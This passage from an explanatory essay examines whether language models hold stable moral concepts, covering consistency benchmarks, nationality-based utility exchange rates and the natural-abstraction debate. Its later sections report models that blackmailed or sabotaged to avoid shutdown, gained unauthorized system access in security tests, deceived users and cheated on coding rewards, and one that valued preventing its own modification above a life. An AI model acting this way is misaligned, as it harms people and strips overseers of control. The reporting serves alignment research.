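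The added sentences are closer to evidence. Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, and a sensible person might also give weight to what those people thought. In a harder case, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". His confidence may reveal something about how he spoke to her, but it doesn't change what he did.

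A better test presents the same conflict from each side in turn. If a model sides with the narrator both times, its judgments contradict each other, and a researcher can detect this without knowing who was right. ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from advice posts, measures how often this happens. According to Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, ELEPHANT found it in nearly half of cases.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used this benchmark to test whether training a model to write better arguments also improves its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the winning arguments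 earned a reward. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

For the last column below, the researchers put four carefully chosen examples in the prompt instead of training the model.

| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with both narrators | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
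| Accepts the narrator's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

Training halved the dependence on order but hardly affected the tendency to side with whoever was speaking. A model can therefore gain one symmetry without the other, and a test that only reverses the options would have missed the more serious problem. The improvement also didn't extend to comparisons of two arguments written by people, where the model's preference depended on their order in 38.5 percent of pairs after training, up from 29.9 percent before.

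The selected examples made the model side with both narrators less often, while random examples did not. But the model then accepted the narrator's framing far more often and labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. Refusing to choose is an easy way to be consistent, because the refusal is the same in either order. These results come from one small model and a single training run per setup, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models.

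### Lives in different countries

Impartiality between people is a stronger requirement than consistency under rewording. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested impartiality in *Utility Engineering* with thousands of forced choices. In each one, the model read descriptions of two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and had to answer A or B to indicate which implied state of the world it preferred.

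The researchers assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose the values that best predicted the model's answers through

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. They then fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. Two numbers of lives are exchangeable when their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

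N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

An impartial model would have the same b for every country, and every exchange rate between lives would be 1. GPT-4o's fitted rate was roughly 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life.

A ratio this large can come from strong favoritism or from weak attention to numbers. It means that nationality affects the answer as much as a tenfold difference in the number of lives. Suppose, for illustration, that a model chose to save ten people over one only 70 percent of the time. With equal variances, choosing one Japanese life over one American life 70 percent of the time would then give a ratio of ten to one.

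The prompt's wording also keeps the answers from directly showing whom the model would save. The model has to choose the better state of the world, and nothing in the prompt states that the people in the other option die. News that doctors saved 100 people in a country may also suggest other things about that country.

Forced-choice questions also prevent models from saying they are indifferent. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "equal" and "depends" to questions about general preferences, 24 models chose them between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. But indifference alone can't explain the differences between countries, because Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked option A would appear neutral. A consistent preference for one country is still an asymmetry, even if it only affects choices between options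 the model otherwise values equally.

The rates also vary between models. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) repeated the experiment on newer models without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 valued deaths in different countries almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the most favored nationality only 33 percent above the least favored. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were the closest to GPT-4o's.

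The relative value Gemini 2.5 Flash placed on people of different races depended on the outcome in question. When the question was about curing terminal illness, the model valued white people far below every other group. For years of healthy life, it valued them about half as much as other groups. For deaths, it valued them above Middle Eastern people, though many of those answers were unusable. Every measure showed some asymmetry, but no single rate describes how the model values people.

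### The same choice inside different tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, placed such choices inside four ordinary writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. They compared the results with those from the bare question, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The order of lives in different regions was among the least stable.

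For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one utility by another, with "no change" set to zero, a slightly different method from that of Mazeika and colleagues. The ratio becomes erratic when an outcome is close to neutral, which affects the median less than the extremes, where the factors reached 20 or more. The changes in rank don't depend on the ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of the AI itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in a school essay, in two regions in a video script, and in no regions in the other contexts.

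Context mattered more than wording. In a related test that ranked countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy, 37 percent of comparisons between contexts were significant for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10 percent of those between paraphrases. This is consistent with the large effects of rewording that Libert and colleagues found, because they paraphrased entire scenarios, while Trhlik and colleagues paraphrased short questions.

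A model can have good reason to answer differently in a writing task, since a Reddit post might express what Reddit users think. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' own preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. If a model is giving its own view, though, the value it assigns to a life shouldn't depend on whether that view appears in an essay or a video.

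It is also uncertain whether these rates affect anything besides answers to such questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no sign in 8,400 blind comparisons that models produce better work when an outcome with a higher fitted utility is at stake. The utilities tested included those for lives saved in different countries. This is evidence against treating the utilities as goals, but they could still influence advice.

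### Comparisons with people

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions. It says it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. A flip rate of 24.3 percent can't show that models are less consistent than people without human verdicts on the same rewritten posts. A matching human rate wouldn't make the flips correct either, since people can be wrong to let the wording sway them.

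In a partial comparison for the effect of option order, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had models choose the better of two arguments that people had already rated. The larger Gemma model, with 31 billion weights, changed its choice with the order in 16.6 percent of pairs when the human ratings were nearly equal and in 2.6 percent when people strongly preferred one argument, so it was inconsistent mostly on close calls. The small model changed its choice in 35.1 percent of the nearly equal pairs and still did so in 22.7 percent of the pairs where people had a strong preference.

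Models can exaggerate human partiality. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models closely match the average human preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are more mixed. If 60 percent of people would spare one group, a model that always spares it turns a modest asymmetry into a complete one.

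The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the leading models of late 2026. Later models may behave differently, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in how they valued lives by country.

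## What the evidence implies for learned concepts of human values

A model that changes its verdict when someone retells a story may lack a stable concept of fault, or it may have one and fail to apply it. The difference matters for making AI systems act as people want. If models already have a good concept of what people value, developers mainly have to get them to act on it. Otherwise, good behavior in familiar situations is weak evidence of good behavior in unfamiliar ones.

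*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, a set of research notes, suggests describing a concept by its symmetries, meaning the changes after which the concept still applies. A flower is still a flower after someone moves it, looks at it from another side, or lets it wilt. Similarly, someone who understands fairness knows which changes to a situation leave it fair. A model might learn which changes these are, or it might learn only regularities in how people write about fairness.

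### The argument for optimism

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The structure of the world favors certain concepts.
2. Many kinds of capable learner find these concepts, because they are useful for prediction.
3. The things people value, or goodness itself, are among these concepts.
4. Therefore, a capable model trained on human data has them.

A concept that fits the first two premises is a natural abstraction. John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who proposed the idea, applies it to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The essay's main example is a tree. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise in the air drowns out their effects. A learner with limited memory therefore does best to keep only a summary of the tree. This would explain why networks with different designs and training data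 often have a single neuron, or direction in their activity, that responds to trees.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest could make the same predictions without such a summary. It would contain the trees, but finding them would require a further rule. Wentworth hopes that networks represent human values as simply as they represent trees, so that later training can use the representation. In the essay, he put the probability of this at about 70 percent. He later explained that the figure was for the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, because they differ so much between distant cultures.

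Two people who disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety can still share the concepts of liberty and safety. A model could share both concepts too, but have no reliable way to weigh one against the other. Evidence that models understand the things people value is therefore only weak evidence that they have learned human values.

A model that has learned the right concept must also use it. Wentworth gives this step a probability of only 10 to 20 percent, which makes the whole path about 10 percent likely. Developers train models on some record of what people want, such as ratings of answers. The ratings fit the rule "do what people value", but they also fit "do what raters approve of", just as some entries fit both addition and XOR. Further entries from an addition table would favor addition, but when values and approval differ, the ratings follow approval, so more ratings can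 favor the wrong rule. Wentworth's scenario needs ratings that are accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn how raters behave, and Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

### Have models found the concept of good?

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, directs a research program on safe AI at the UK funding agency ARIA. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns for slower AI development, he makes a much bolder claim. He says that frontier models have "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", and that this happened somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks it happened because the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them.

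Davidad expands on this in a second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, with an interviewer who writes as Vals. Language models learn from human literature before developers train them to pursue goals. AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, had no such training, and Davidad regards it as proof that strategic skill can develop without moral sense. He expects models that start from human literature to move closer to goodness as they improve themselves, but he still sees a 5 to 8 percent risk, which he considers unacceptable.

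A model could understand human values and still behave badly, just as a calculus student can understand differentiation and still make mistakes in an exam. Davidad agrees that models often deceive their users. He attributes this to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewards cheating, and to system prompts written as if the model were an adversary.

This makes the claim hard to test. In the algebra experiments, grokking meant a measurable jump in accuracy on unseen entries, but Davidad says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the concept of good at all. He says that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and his own confidence returned through conversations with models. Alfour objects that long conversations also shape the person having them. He would give more weight to impressions from someone who had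 put models in many real moral situations and classified how well they acted.

Davidad thinks that many kinds of minds would converge on the same idea of goodness, and that this idea would not favor keeping most of the future under human control. It differs from human values, so even if he is right, a model that learned it might not do what people now want. Human writing is also weaker evidence for his version of the argument than for Wentworth's, because it shows what people value rather than what other kinds of minds would come to value.

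Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found a natural abstraction of good. People's moral reasoning works best close to everyday experience and fails badly outside it, and models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. He argues that if morality were like computing integrals, there would be an agreed definition, whole classes of solved problems, and known tools for solving them. Davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. He suggests that the rule of law and the rights to life and property may be early solutions of this kind. Alfour answers that these rights come with so many qualifications that people evidently don't understand them.

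The two also disagreed about abortion. Davidad gave it almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy but considered it extremely severe once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour rejected both the low early weight and the idea that viability makes such a difference. There may still be a right answer, but their disagreement shows how hard it would be to check whether a model had found it.

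Alfour's examples of what would count as progress include reliable solutions to coordination problems, answers to long-standing moral disputes that become common knowledge, and a way of dividing morality into parts that moral experts find clarifying. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. This prediction is useful, but widespread agreement would be poor evidence if models had persuaded people to agree.

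### Agreement that breaks under pressure

Learners can also share a concept because they are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game in which an agent can turn each pixel of a six-by-six grid black or white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for a white rim and a black center. If both have to use short programs, the first needs the concepts "top" and "bottom" and the second needs "rim" and "center". Both agents see the same world in the same way, but their goals lead them to different concepts.

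A defender of natural abstractions replies in the comments that the hypothesis applies to learners with general abilities, which eventually need nearly all the natural concepts in their environment. This reply makes the second premise testable, because the hypothesis would be false if such learners still formed different concepts because of their different goals. The reply also fits language models better than the agents in the game, since a model that predicts human writing needs some concept of what people call good.

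*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that learners often converge but explains it the way biologists explain the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Both animals had to swim fast, and both had a backbone. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look very different. Convergence on an abstraction may likewise depend on learners having similar data, designs and training pressures, and learners may no longer converge when these change.

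The essay's main example is Fort and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier and a person agree about nearly every photograph of an apple. But a search can find a tiny change to the pixels that makes the classifier confidently label the apple a toaster, while a person still sees the apple with a little noise. The classifier's concept of an apple matches the human one on natural photographs and differs from it almost everywhere else.

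Fort and colleagues then trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to agree across them. Fooling these classifiers required changes that people could recognize. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain meant adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. The classifiers could learn the human-like concept from the same kind of images, but only with an additional constraint, a form of symmetry under changes of scale.

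A concept of goodness could fail in the same way as the apple. A model might agree with people about ordinary situations, but a powerful system that searched for the best outcome by the model's standards could find one that people would consider terrible. This search is a much harder test than rewording a story because it looks specifically for places where the model's concept differs from people's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) similarly calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

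*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open which kind of concept models have. Its main point is that both hypotheses predict that people and models will agree under ordinary conditions, so such agreement can't show which hypothesis is right.

### How values differ from learned symmetries

The algebra networks are the clearest case of learning a real structure rather than a regularity in their examples, but they had several advantages that a model learning values lacks.

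Researchers knew which group the algebra networks had to learn, but people disagree about which changes are irrelevant to a value judgment, such as a change in the victim's nationality. This weakens the third premise. If people who agree on all the facts still disagree about the relevant symmetries, there may be several coherent concepts of good, just as addition and XOR both define legitimate groups.

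Evidence that very different learners arrive at the same concept would help restore the premise. Researchers could train models on texts from different moral traditions, or give models different goals, and compare the resulting concepts. They would have to keep the models otherwise alike and make sure none had learned from another's output. So far the evidence is only anecdotal. One commenter on the dialogue between Davidad and Alfour reports that earlier versions of DeepSeek moralized more about drug use when answering in Russian, which suggests that the model had learned the attitudes of each language's writers.

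The algebra networks also trained on a random sample of the table, so every member of the group appeared many times. Human writing covers everyday conflicts thoroughly but contains few realistic accounts of some choices that advanced AI systems may face, such as what to do with power over everyone else. These gaps resemble the missing pose of one digit more than randomly missing table entries. They weaken the second premise, because a learner may find the right concept where examples are plentiful and a simpler substitute where they are scarce.

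Indirect evidence could fill some of these gaps, as seasonal words did for the months, but the model would also learn any blind spot that most writers share. Examples for which rival moral concepts imply different answers would be more informative, if people could agree on the answers. Researchers could also withhold a whole type of moral situation from training and test the model on it.

The lack of a complete answer key for moral questions is harder to overcome. Researchers can usually compare a model only with human judgments, which may share the model's mistakes. This weakens the conclusion most directly, because a model could have the right concept without anyone being able to confirm it. Consistency tests can expose contradictions, but a model could pass all of them and still be wrong.

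Looking inside the model might partly make up for this. Wu and colleagues could use the weights of some algebra networks to guarantee their accuracy. Wentworth considers finding the representation of human values in a model the main obstacle. Wu and colleagues knew what a correct circuit would compute, but Wentworth acknowledges that nobody knows what form human values would take inside a network or whether researchers would recognize them.

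### Knowing a value and acting on it

Another commenter on the dialogue objects that a model may represent what "good" means without acting on it. This objection does not refute any of the three premises, because they concern only what a model represents.

There is direct evidence that a model can have a relevant concept without that concept determining its action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid a shutdown. In one example, the model writes that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then argues that its goal justifies doing so.

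Similar problems have occurred outside fiction. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

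### How far trained values generalize

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to close this gap. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it then took the unethical action, averaged over the three types of scenario.

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Unethical actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
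| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | about 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Examples of good behavior helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the behavior helped much more. The advice conversations were the most efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of unethical actions rose to 19 percent.

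Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehavior in the test but not in separate audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in a broader audit. This matches the distinction between in-range success and transfer, which the test scores alone would not have revealed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

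Other results look like failures and repairs of a symmetry. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name makes no moral difference, so part of what the model had learned was how a character called Claude behaves. In another experiment, researchers added descriptions of irrelevant software tools to training conversations about harmful requests and varied the system prompts. Behavior in the test scenarios then improved faster. This resembles data augmentation, because the modified conversations train the model to treat a harmful request as unacceptable even when tools are present.

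In another set of experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results somewhat support Wentworth's idea that training can draw on a concept the model already has, since a small amount of advice changed how the model acted in a very different setting. But the model may instead have drawn on a character it knew from fiction and learned from the constitution which values that character should have.

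Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that such explanations can change how a model generalizes from the same training. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents explaining that it preferred certain cheeses because it valued affordable things, and a second copy on documents explaining that it preferred them because it valued American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

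The conversations fit both values, and the documents determined which one the model learned. Preferences about cheese are too arbitrary to test whether goodness is a natural abstraction, but the experiment shows that examples of good behavior may not reveal which value a model has learned from them. The same method also worked on a more serious problem, reducing unethical actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the example conversations reduced them nearly as much on their own.

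Experience with newer models has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over to a limited set of tests, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and who say they can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. Together, the two reports suggest that trained values can generalize widely but that developers can't yet count on it.

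### Building moral consistency in

Designers could try to guarantee some consistency instead of relying on training. *Alignment from equivariance* proposes treating moral principles as symmetries and building them into a model's architecture. For example, replacing one name with another in a question about embezzlement should change only the name in the answer. Built-in symmetries also hold on unfamiliar inputs and can greatly reduce the training data needed. However, the paper acknowledges that it has no mechanism for building in even one moral principle.

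For the simplest changes, averaging over a group can make a model's answers consistent or nearly so. Averaging the model's scores over both orders of two options, after matching each score to its option, removes any dependence on order. Averaging over a few random swaps of names from a fixed list would make the answers nearly consistent across such swaps.

But even a name can matter. The author concedes that a report of a random assault might call for different questions if the victim is called Ahmed rather than Colin, presumably because the assault on Ahmed could be a hate crime. A model exactly equivariant to names could not make this distinction.

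Rewording is harder because it doesn't form a group. Small edits may each seem to preserve the facts, but a chain of them can lead from "took" to "stole", just as a series of small rotations can turn a 6 into a 9. Retelling a story from the other side can also lose information that a second retelling can't restore. Retelling a story accurately also requires understanding it, so the guarantee would depend on another trained model's judgment.

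Moral principles can also conflict in a way that geometric symmetries don't. The author hopes to borrow methods for combining rotation with translation, but a network can respect both at once. No model can value all lives equally and also give extra weight to compatriots. Someone has to choose between these principles before an engineer can build either in, and the architecture would then enforce that choice even where it was wrong. The proposal is therefore most useful for symmetries that hardly anyone disputes, such as invariance to the order of the options.
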